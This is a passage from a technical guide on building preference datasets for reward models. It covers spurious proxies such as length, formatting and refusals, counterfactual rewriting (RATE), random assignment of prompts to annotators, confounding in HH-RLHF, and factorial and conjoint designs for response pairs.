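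The features have no names at this point, so for each one a language model reads five pairs with large values of the feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "refuses user's request". Another language model then applies the description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Finally, they fit a separate regression for each feature, controlling for length:

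P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·d).

Here z is the value of the feature, d is the difference in word count, and β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is the average change in the predicted chance that an answer is chosen when it has more of the feature than the other answer.

In the Arena data, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing lowered it by 31. The researchers found that in many of the pairs with the strongest refusals, the refusal was a correct response to a toxic request and voters had chosen the unsafe alternative. A reward model trained on these votes could learn that refusing is bad in general.

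A model trained on other datasets would learn the opposite. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Arena and on Reddit, where upvotes served as the labels, but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Arena, but in PRISM it hurt more than any other feature compared. Developers often combine such datasets, and opposite effects can then cancel out, as in the earlier example of conciseness in summaries and stories. An effect measured on someone else's data is therefore a reason for developers to check for the proxy in their own data, where its size and direction may differ.

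WIMHF also found a feature that few teams would have listed. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked. A user who asked for elegant clothes for a formal event, for instance, received advice to rent or buy second-hand. Dislike of the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still apply the penalty to questions where sustainability matters. Which features WIMHF can find depends on how the developers sampled the answers for comparison.

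Movva and colleagues warn that the effects they report are correlations and that they "cannot be sure if these features causally affect human preference". Each regression controls only for length, so the 19 points for Markdown could partly reflect better content from the models that use it most. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results are little help in understanding how formatting and accuracy are related. The correlations are still useful to a team collecting feedback, because the same confounds can mislead a model trained on the data.

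The method also doesn't find everything. On average, its features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but the figure ranged from 93% on Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF. Other tools can find more candidate proxies. *UNMASK* (2026) applies automatic discovery to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and recovers length, formatting and refusal cues without being told to look for them. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label almost perfectly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for a reward model's scores and uses edited answers to filter them. Its findings include redundant elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty, which are more specific than "length" or "confidence" and so easier to act on.

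### Rewriting an answer twice

To learn whether length itself affects a score, the team has to change an answer's length and keep everything else the same. A language model can shorten a long answer, but it is likely to correct typos and grammar too, and the reward model may respond to those changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) deal with this by rewriting the answer a second time to restore the original attribute, in this case length.

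Let R(y) be the reward for answer y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that has the attribute if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0. For an answer that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For an answer that starts without it, the estimate is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The average of δ over the dataset estimates the attribute's effect. Neither formula uses the original answer's score. Both texts in each comparison come from the rewriter, so its unintended corrections appear in both and cancel on average.

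The researchers tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the reward model's score. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after being rewritten to begin with a consonant, because the rewriter had also fixed the typos, and still scored −5.6 after being rewritten again to begin with a vowel. The single-rewrite method compares the original with the first rewrite, so it wrongly estimates that an initial vowel changes the score by −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across the dataset, the RATE estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages moved further from zero.

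A correlation shows which answers score well in a particular dataset. RATE estimates how the score would change if someone altered one attribute of an answer, as a policy does when it pads its answers to gain reward. The proof that RATE works assumes that unintended edits are equally likely whichever way the attribute is changed, and that their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's own effect. Shortening an answer may well remove facts that lengthening it does not restore, so it is worth reading some of the rewrites to check the first assumption. RATE costs only about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

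On real reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects of length than simple averages did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of those averages. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewriting to make pairs for five proxies and showed them to people and to four reward models. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per proxy, and the majority decided. The table compares these results with rates in collected data. The collected-data rates for lists and jargon come from a 2,500-pair sample of the reward models' own training set, and the others come from the studies above. Each figure is the share of choices that went to the answer with more of the proxy.

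| Proxy | Collected data | People, rewritten pairs | Reward models, rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 55.7% (WebGPT) | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Lists and structure | 65.5% | about the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Flattery | 52 to 59% | about 50% | similar to people |
| Vagueness | no figure | far below the models | about 61% |

Jargon shows most clearly why the team needs both kinds of measurement. In the training sample, the labels favoured the answer with jargon slightly more than half the time, but when the rewriter added jargon to an answer, people chose that version only about one time in five. The results probably differ because jargon in the original data accompanied expertise or something else that annotators valued. The reward models had not learned people's dislike of jargon and showed almost no preference either way. Across the five proxies,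 the average correlation between having more of the proxy and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

The averages don't show that people and reward models had matching preferences about lists. If the team regards lists as a proxy, this match reflects annotator bias, which balancing the sample does not remove. For length, the results are more consistent with those of Reber and colleagues than they first appear. A rate of 60.1% is only a moderate preference for the longer version, but people usually chose the shorter one.

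After excluding ties and split votes, about 90 pairs remained for most proxies, so the human rates in these comparisons are uncertain by up to 10 points either way. The rewrites also did not always isolate one feature. In one published example, a lengthened answer about exercise gains a recommended duration and a mention of cortisol, so it differs in information and jargon as well as length. The researchers themselves served as the judges for vagueness.

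The team can run the same test on its own annotators before the main collection, which takes 300 judgements per proxy. If the annotators are indifferent to length in the rewritten pairs but the pilot labels still favour long answers, the sample is the likely cause, and the team can correct it by choosing pairs differently. If the annotators favour length in the rewritten pairs too, the team also has to change how they judge, or add rewritten pairs with corrected labels afterwards.

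## Assigning prompts to annotators

Once the team knows which proxies to watch for, it has to decide which annotators judge which prompts. In many collections, annotators write their own prompts and then choose between the answers. This yields realistic prompts at little cost. But an annotator's aims then influence both the prompt and the choice, so a reward model can learn what certain annotators like instead of what makes a good answer to certain kinds of prompts.

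### Aims that shape both the prompt and the choice

The medical experts in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example ask technical questions and also like technical answers. In an illustration with invented figures, half of the annotators are experts and half are lay people. Experts choose the more technical of two answers 80% of the time and lay people choose it 30% of the time, regardless of the question. Experts write 90% of the technical questions, and lay people write 90% of the everyday ones.

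If annotators judge answers to their own questions, the more technical answer wins 75% of comparisons on technical questions and 35% on everyday ones. The type of question seems to shift preferences by 40 percentage points, although no individual annotator's preference depends on it. If questions were assigned at random, both figures would be 55%. A reward model trained on the self-written data would favor more technical answers to technical questions, whoever asks them.

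The 75% figure is accurate for the people who currently ask technical questions, and 55% would underestimate how often they prefer the technical answer. But 75% becomes misleading when the mix of users changes, for example when more lay people start asking technical questions. A team that knows the separate figures of 80% and 30% can calculate the average for any mix. To learn those figures, it has to record who judged what and have both groups judge both types of question.

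People from different groups tend to ask about different topics. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let 1,500 participants choose their own topics and sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 clusters. They then tested whether age, gender, religion and other traits predicted the topic. About 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level, roughly ten times what chance would produce. Older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel. But the groups' topics overlapped a good deal. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?", and people's preferences differed even when they asked the same thing.

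In HH-RLHF, the prompts judged for helpfulness and those judged for harmfulness barely overlap. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data in two parts. In one, crowdworkers asked for help or advice and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which the dataset treats as the worse answer. The two parts also differed in the source of the answers. About 95% of the comparisons in the harmfulness part used the project's earliest model, against 37% in the helpfulness part. Only about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data, so their personal habits are hard to separate from the aims they were following.

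*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) reports that reward models trained on the combined data learned to score answers to harmful requests by harmlessness and answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness.

### Varying the confound in HH-RLHF

To break this link, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the augmented data to control how closely prompts and aims went together. They define

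ρ = P(type(X) = C),

the share of training examples in which the type of prompt matches the annotator's aim, C. This ρ is a share and not a correlation, so chance assignment corresponds to 0.5. The original HH-RLHF data correspond to 1.

The researchers built six training sets of 30,000 examples, half of them under each aim. The reward models received the text and the aim but not the type of prompt. The researchers built the models on the same text representations as in the UltraFeedback experiment and trained each one five times for every value of ρ. They tested the models separately on matched cases, such as an ordinary request judged for helpfulness, and mismatched ones, such as an ordinary request judged for harmlessness. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

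| ρ | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial | Matched: base | Matched: multihead | Matched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
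| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

At ρ = 1, every model scores below 55% on mismatched cases, little better than guessing. Accuracy on those cases rises steadily as assignment approaches random. Accuracy on matched cases falls by two or three points, probably because random assignment halves their number in a training set of fixed size. A team whose users will always resemble its annotators would lose a little accuracy from random assignment.

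The base model simply takes the aim as one more input alongside the text. The multihead model first turns the text into a shared representation without knowing the aim, then passes it to one of two output networks, one for each aim. This makes it harder for the model to tie a type of prompt to an aim. The adversarial model adds a third network that tries to guess the aim from the shared representation. Its training objective is

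min over θ, w₀, w₁ and max over φ of L_R(θ, w₀, w₁) − λ·L_adv(θ, φ).

L_R is the ordinary penalty for mispredicting choices, and L_adv is the third network's error in guessing the aim. Training adjusts the third network's weights, φ, to reduce that error. It also adjusts the shared network's weights, θ, to increase the error and so remove whatever reveals the aim. The output networks have weights w₀ and w₁, and λ, set to 1 here, controls how much L_adv counts.

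At ρ = 0.9, the adversarial model is 3.0 points more accurate than the base model on mismatched cases. Lowering ρ to 0.5 with the base model gains 4.1 points, and doing both gains 7.8. But at ρ = 1, the two more elaborate models do slightly worse than the base model. At that setting, the output network for helpfulness is not trained on any prompts meant to provoke harm, and changing the architecture cannot supply the missing comparisons.

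The experiment is easier than the real task in one respect, because its aims were simulated and given to the models. Real annotators may have several aims at once and state none of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for their reasons, or inferring their aims from background information and earlier interactions.

People labelled the matched cases and GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones, so lowering ρ also trained the models more on predicting GPT-3.5's labels, which may account for part of the gain on mismatched cases. When GPT-3.5 labelled under the original aim, it agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers.

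Discarding the aim is unsafe even with random assignment. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels without indicating which aim applied to each. They tested it on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness labels. They prove that a model of this kind ranks answers by their average chance of beating other answers across all annotators and aims, a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule gives a strong objection from a few people no more weight than a mild preference from the same number of others.

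### Dealing prompts from a shared pool

The team can avoid the confound by pooling all prompts and assigning them to annotators at random. Search engine evaluators have long done this. *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, by Chouldechova and Mease, reports that search engine evaluators most commonly sample queries from search logs and assign them to assessors at random.

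In the running example, the team uses 32 of its 1,000 response pairs to train annotators and reserves 8 as a common set. The remaining 960 include 240 for each of four types of prompt. The 24 annotators form four groups of six. For each combination of annotator group and prompt type, the table compares the number of judgements if annotators judged their own prompts (invented figures) with the number under the team's plan.

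| Annotator group | Medical | Coding | Teaching | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 180 → 60 | 0 → 60 | 10 → 60 | 50 → 60 |
| Programmers | 10 → 60 | 180 → 60 | 0 → 60 | 50 → 60 |
| Teachers | 20 → 60 | 10 → 60 | 160 → 60 | 50 → 60 |
| General public | 40 → 60 | 20 → 60 | 30 → 60 | 150 → 60 |

If pairs were assigned purely at random, each combination would get 60 judgements on average, but about a third of the combinations would be off by more than seven. Blocking removes this unevenness. The team shuffles the 240 pairs of each type separately, assigns 60 to each group, and then assigns ten of those to each person in the group, so the particular pairs a person gets are still random.

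All 24 annotators also judge the common set, which contains two pairs of each type. This brings the load to 48 judgements per person and 1,152 in total. Because everyone judges the same text, disagreement on these eight pairs shows how much the annotators differ. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) used the same proportion with six annotators, who each judged ten regular items and two shared ones and saw both types of prompt.

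Eight pairs are too few for a detailed comparison of groups, and nobody has time to judge all 960. An incomplete block design is a compromise that gives each response pair to only some of the groups but has any two groups share the same number of pairs. If two of the four groups judge each pair, there are six possible combinations of groups. The team gives each combination 160 pairs, 40 of each type. It can then compare any two groups on the same 160 pairs, but every pair needs a second judgement.

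Some questions require annotators with relevant expertise. A member of the public can say whether an explanation of a drug dose is clear but probably not whether the dose is right, and may judge accuracy by the length of the answer instead. Random assignment could then add this bias even as it removes a confound. For such questions, the team can randomly assign the accuracy checks among clinicians and have the other groups judge only clarity.

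### Analysing the judgements

The earlier model with two weights can now let the weight on length vary:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w_a·a + (w_l + g + t + u)·l + v).

As before, a and l show which answer is accurate and which is longer. g is the extra weight that the annotator's group gives to length, t is the extra weight for that type of prompt, and u is the individual's departure from the group. v covers anything else about the pair that makes answer A more attractive. The analyst treats u and v as random draws centred on zero, which pulls extreme estimates based on few judgements back towards the average. Several people must judge the same pair for v to be estimated, which is one reason for the common set.

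The analyst could also fit this model to the self-written data if the team had recorded the groups. But in the table's first set of figures, being a clinician has a correlation of 0.64 with judging a medical prompt. By the variance formula given earlier, that would inflate the variance of both effects by about 70% if they were the only two in the analysis. The analyst also couldn't tell whether clinicians want longer answers on coding questions, because no clinician judged one. The planned assignment brings the correlation to zero and puts 60 judgements in every cell. However, 60 judgements estimate a rate only to within about 13 percentage points either way, so the rates in single cells are best treated with caution.

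If a model leaves out the individual effect, u, the ratings of a few unusual annotators can look like a difference between groups. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed ratings of harmful language with separate effects for annotators and texts. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own. An earlier study of one of these datasets had reported such effects, and Maurer et al. suggest that the results may differ because they added an effect for each annotator. Some interactions were still clear. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

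Their method needs one change for comparisons. An annotator effect on ratings captures general harshness, but a harsh annotator is equally harsh to both answers in a pair, so the harshness cancels out. The annotator effect therefore has to act on the weight of a feature, as u does here.

### Judges who did not ask the question

The main objection to assigned prompts is that the judge doesn't know what the person who asked wanted. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) suggests how much a third party can miss. It compared the emotions that writers said they had expressed in their posts with the labels other people gave. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0 to 0.45. Emotions are an extreme case because only the writer has direct access to them. The objection is strongest for qualities such as tone, empathy and the right amount of detail. It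 matters less for facts that don't depend on who asked, such as whether Cyril Ramaphosa is president of South Africa.

Assigned prompts may also be less natural, and a fixed pool can miss things that users ask. But *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots on their own questions, warns that the influence of answer style is hard to separate from genuine preference when prompts are unconstrained. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that letting participants choose their topics complicates controlled experiments.

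A team can combine prompts specified in advance with prompts that annotators write themselves. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), includes both. Its 3,603 annotators compared answers and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt. The shared prompts allow comparisons between people, and the annotators' own prompts widen the range of topics. However, prompts were specified in advance only for the first turn of a conversation. Annotators wrote all the later messages, so their aims could influence the prompts from the second turn on.

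The team could also measure how much the missing context affects judgements. Suppose each of the 24 annotators writes five prompts. For each prompt, the author, a randomly chosen colleague from the same group and one person from another group judge the pair of responses, which makes 360 judgements. Comparing authors with their colleagues shows the effect of having asked the question, while comparing those colleagues with the outsiders shows the effect of the group. Where authors differ from the others, their judgements are not necessarily better, since they may like being agreed with.

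If the gap is large, the team can pass some of the context on to annotators. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, annotators read a description of the intended user and judged which answer served that user better. The team could ask prompt writers for a short note on what they need the answer for and show it to every annotator. It could also assign the aim at random, asking some annotators to judge for a specialist and others for a beginner. This makes the aim known and independent of the prompt, as in the HH-RLHF experiment at ρ = 0.5. However, people may be poor at imagining someone else's needs.

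### What assignment leaves unchanged

Assigning prompts at random does not change who the annotators are. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, chose annotators with the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 people from PRISM, matched it to the US adult population on seven traits, and gave each person equal weight regardless of how many comparisons they had supplied. Models trained on the panel's choices followed a set of principles from a representative group of Americans more closely than models trained on everyone's choices. But PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so selecting different people also selected different prompts, and either could explain the improvement.

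Random assignment also doesn't change the answers. The original 900-to-100 split carries over, so each combination of group and prompt type has about 54 pairs in which the accurate answer is longer and about six in which it is shorter. Every group now sees the same correlation between accuracy and length, and a reward model can learn to reward length instead of accuracy as easily as before.

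## Building and selecting response pairs

The team has to change the responses themselves to break the link between accuracy and length. A preference dataset can measure a preference only on features that differ within its response pairs. Movva and colleagues call these features the dataset's *measurable preferences*. They depend only on the responses, so a team can check them before paying for any labels.

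### Sampling answers that differ

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 language models. According to Movva and colleagues, these answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model to write four answers at once that would represent diverse values. Its answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, while the style stays fairly constant. The datasets also differ in their annotators and topics, so the sampling method is a likely but unproven explanation for the contrast.

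Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, compared the two ways of sampling on the same 60 everyday prompts. They classified answers as secular or traditional, and as favouring self-expression or survival (economic and physical security). When they drew four independent answers from a model, on average across models only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that favoured survival. When they asked for "four responses that represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not reliably broaden the range of values. All four methods they tested for adapting a model to each kind of value worked better with one model's deliberately varied answers than with independent answers from 21 models.

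The same arithmetic applies to short, accurate answers. Suppose 4% of a model's answers are both short and accurate. Four independent samples will include at least one such answer for only 15% of prompts, and the team would need 23 samples per prompt to reach 60%. Asking the model directly for a long answer and a short one takes far fewer samples.

### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Developers often create a difference in quality by pairing a strong model's answer with a weak one's. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the difference between the two answers matters most, and that even two mediocre answers can teach a better model something. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes using this idea after further imitation of answers from the model Qwen3 32B had begun to make the Olmo model worse. The developers paired those answers with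 even worse ones and trained on the contrast. The method is inexpensive because the stronger model's answer automatically counts as the better one, so nobody has to judge.

It also ties quality to each model's style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how closely. Let p_s be the share of the strong model's answers that have some feature, and p_w the share of the weak model's. If the strong model's answer is always labelled as better, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

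1/2 + |p_s − p_w| / 2,

with a coin toss whenever the answers match. If the strong model writes long answers to 80% of prompts and the weak one to 20%, length predicts 80% of the labels. Human judges would loosen the link only a little. If they chose the strong model's answer nine times in ten, with errors unrelated to length, length would still predict 74%. The formula also applies within each type of prompt, so opposite gaps can cancel in the total, as in the earlier example of coding questions and small talk.

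Curci and colleagues tested the method by regenerating the answers in an existing dataset. The original dataset, with answers from many models ranked by a language model, raised a small Olmo model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The original data had both more sources and an external judge, so this comparison can't separate their effects. In a further experiment, adding more source models without a judge made up part of the difference for most of the models they trained. Adding sources helps because the better answers no longer all share one model's habits. But if stronger models generally write longer answers, adding sources doesn't help, because length still correlates with quality across the whole pool.

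Even a small stylistic difference between paired responses can have a large effect if the preferred response always differs in the same direction. In a controlled experiment, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the preferred answer was the one with more bold section headings, for example three instead of two. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings produced no such increase.

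Response pairs from varied sources can be less safe than pairs from a single source. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models on several kinds of pairs and measured how often jailbreak prompts then succeeded. Jailbreaks succeeded most often when the pairs set an answer from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, against one from the trained model itself. With the GPT-4o pairs, the training error fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which suggests that the model was learning to distinguish the two sources by style. Pairs drawn from a pool of several models did better, and pairs drawn entirely from the trained model's own answers did best. The methods hardly differed on general benchmarks. In both this study and the one by Curci and colleagues, training did the most harm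 when an answer's source predicted its label.

The team can avoid that arrangement by taking both answers in a pair from the same model, or by using each model equally often for the accurate and the inaccurate answer. It may lose little by giving up very weak answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that raising the quality of the preferred answer clearly improved training, while varying the quality of the rejected answer had no consistent effect. The paper measured quality with a reward model, which may itself have relied on proxies, and its finding is in some tension with the Olmo developers' decision to make the rejected answers as poor as possible. Still, the finding suggests that an inaccurate answer can be useful even if it matches the accurate one in style and length.

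### Four answers and six pairs

A factorial plan for accuracy and length uses all six pairings of the four kinds of answer described earlier.

| Pair | Features that differ | First sample | Factorial plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate long, inaccurate long | accuracy | 0 | 167 |
| Accurate short, inaccurate short | accuracy | 0 | 167 |
| Accurate long, accurate short | length | 0 | 167 |
| Inaccurate long, inaccurate short | length | 0 | 167 |
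| Accurate long, inaccurate short | both, in the usual direction | 900 | 167 |
| Accurate short, inaccurate long | both, in the opposite direction | 100 | 167 |

In the last row, accuracy and length favor different responses, and reward models often choose wrongly in such pairs. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that a leading model picked the better answer only 46.6% of the time when style favored the worse one, slightly below chance.

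The plan can also show whether length is worth the same in accurate and inaccurate answers. Let w_al be half of the difference found by subtracting length's value in inaccurate answers from its value in accurate ones. In the earlier example, where annotators gave 3, 2 or 0 points, length is worth 1 point in an accurate answer and nothing in an inaccurate one, so w_al is 0.5. In the full model, accuracy is worth w_a + w_al in long answers and w_a − w_al in short ones. Statisticians call w_al an *interaction*, and w_a and w_l *main effects*.

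The choice of pairs determines how precisely the team can estimate each of these. The table gives standard errors for 1,000 pairs, assuming weak preferences as before.

| Plan | Accuracy, w_a | Length, w_l | Interaction, w_al |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample, 900 and 100 | 0.105 | 0.105 | cannot be estimated |
| Only pairs that differ in both, 500 and 500 | 0.063 | 0.063 | cannot be estimated |
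| Only pairs that differ in one feature, 250 of each | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.063 |
| All six pairs equally | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

Pairs that differ in both features are the most efficient for estimating the two main effects, because each comparison provides information about both, but they provide none about the interaction. Spreading the pairs over all six rows makes it possible to estimate the interaction and raises the standard errors of the main effects by about a fifth. With the 3, 2 and 0 points above, preferences are strong and the standard error of w_al rises to about 0.10, but a true value of 0.5 would still be easy to detect.

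### Writing the missing answers

Few prompts will yield all four answers by sampling alone, so the team has to create some by rewriting. Annotators then decide which version in each rewritten pair is better, as they do for any other pair.

Suppose the team writes all four versions for 250 prompts. Each prompt has six possible pairs, and the team uses four of them, rotating the choice so that each row of the plan gets about 167 pairs. Different annotators judge the four pairs from one prompt, because someone who saw the same answer three times with small changes would soon notice what the team was varying.

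Editing can introduce another proxy. If every accurate answer is an original and every inaccurate one is a copy with an error inserted, any trace of editing predicts the label. To avoid this, the team can start from an accurate answer for half of the prompts and an inaccurate one for the other half, then send all four versions through the same rewriter, as the RATE method does with both texts in its comparisons. Starting from real errors also helps because the mistakes that language models make unprompted are often harder to spot than those they insert on request, which may be just a changed date or name.

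After rewriting, an expert who doesn't know which version is which checks the accuracy of each, and the team counts the words. The short accurate versions may average 60 words and the short inaccurate ones 50, because a correct explanation needs an extra clause. Small gaps like this are tolerable if the analyst uses the actual word counts instead of the labels "long" and "short". If shortening has also removed a fact that the user needed, the pair no longer differs only in length, and the team should rewrite or reclassify it.

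Some combinations of features hardly exist, so rewriters can't supply them. A very short answer to "How do I apply for a student visa?" will leave out most of the steps. The team can often define length relative to the prompt, for instance by comparing a 300-word answer with a 150-word one that keeps every necessary step. This comparison measures the effect of length over the range of lengths at which a complete answer is possible.

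If even this fails, the three remaining answers are accurate and long, inaccurate and long, and inaccurate and short. Equal numbers of the three possible pairs are still enough to estimate w_a and w_l if the interaction is zero. However, the differences in accuracy and length then have a correlation of 0.5, and the standard errors rise to 0.089. The effect of length in accurate answers has to be assumed, because no pair compares a long accurate answer with a short accurate one.

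The gaps will also cluster in certain prompts. Suppose the rewriter fails to produce a short accurate version for 100 of the 250 prompts, and the team drops the affected pairs. The correlation between accuracy and length is only about 0.13 across the remaining pairs, but it is 0.5 within those 100 prompts. If most of those prompts are medical questions, a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of accuracy in medicine. The team should count failures by type of prompt and, when it can, replace a failed prompt with another of the same type.

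### Seven features in eight versions

Two features need four versions of an answer, but seven would need 2^7 = 128. A *fractional factorial design* uses a balanced part of the full set. The smallest one for seven features has eight versions:

| Version | Accurate | Long | Lists | Jargon | Flattery | Confident | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
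| 2 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first three columns contain every combination of accuracy, length and lists. The other four are calculated from them, with "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Jargon is accuracy times length, flattery is accuracy times lists, confidence is length times lists, and emojis are the product of all three. As a result, each feature appears in four of the eight versions. For any two features, two versions have both, two have only the first, two have only the second, and two have neither.

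The eight versions form 28 pairs, and the answers in each pair differ in exactly four of the seven features. If the team spreads 1,000 comparisons evenly over these pairs, about 571 of them provide information about each feature, and each feature's weight has a standard error of 0.084. This is only slightly larger than the 0.077 for two features and their interaction, which illustrates the efficiency that Fisher claimed for factorial experiments.

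The saving means that each of the seven main effects is mixed with three of the 21 interactions between two features. For example, the jargon column is identical to the product of the accuracy and length columns, so the data can't separate the effect of jargon from the interaction between accuracy and length. If w_al is 0.5, as above, the analysis would add 0.5 to the weight for jargon, even if annotators were indifferent to jargon. The jargon estimate also includes the interactions between lists and emojis and between flattery and confidence.

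The team can remove this mixing by adding eight versions with every "yes" and "no" swapped. An interaction that inflated the jargon estimate in the first eight versions deflates it in the second eight, so the two effects cancel. The interactions are still mixed with one another, so the team can learn that some pair of features interacts but not always which pair. A reasonable plan is to use the small design to find the two or three proxies that matter most, then run a full factorial design on those.

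The small design also depends on good editing. Version 2 must be short, accurate, confident and full of emojis, without lists, jargon or flattery, and a rewriter may well miss one of these seven targets. Such errors weaken the balance in every column, so the checks matter more here than in the plan with four answers.

### Lessons from conjoint experiments

Social scientists often run this kind of study on other subjects, using *conjoint experiments*, in which people choose between profiles whose attributes the researchers vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one in which 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The analysis predicts the level of support for each of the eight combinations of three two-level attributes.

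Such studies usually report one of two figures. A *marginal mean* is the share of profiles with a given attribute that people chose, averaged over the other attributes. An *average marginal component effect* is the change in that share when only the attribute changes. In the plan with six pairs, suppose annotators pick an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 90% of the time, ignore length, and split evenly when both answers are equally accurate. The marginal mean is then 77% for accurate answers and 23% for inaccurate ones, an effect of 53 percentage points (calculated before rounding), while long and short answers both score 50%. The 77% is lower than 90% because some accurate answers compete with other accurate answers. Marginal means depend on the mix of pairs, so they are not comparable between datasets with different mixes.

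*MoCa* (2023), which compares language models with people on moral and causal judgements, lists three assumptions behind these estimates: each choice depends only on the attributes shown, not on earlier questions; the order of questions does not matter; and the researchers assign the attributes at random. *MoCa* took its stories from existing experiments instead of generating them at random, so it warns that its estimates may be biased. A team that samples answers from models has the same problem, because the models' tendencies determine which attributes occur together.

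Conjoint experiments on AI answers themselves seem scarce. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) has a similar design. Some of its participants talked to a chatbot whose instructions combined three levels of warmth with three levels of competence, and each of them met all nine combinations twice. But the participants rated the chatbot rather than choosing between answers, and instructing it to be warmer may also have made its replies longer.

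A cheaper way to test such a plan is to use language models in place of human annotators. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tested this substitution in conjoint experiments. The models matched people fairly well on how often they chose each attribute taken alone, but did not consistently reproduce the combinations people chose or the choices of individuals. Simulated annotators may therefore be adequate for finding faulty rewrites, but measuring how people trade off accuracy against length requires human annotators.

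### Choosing pairs by the determinant

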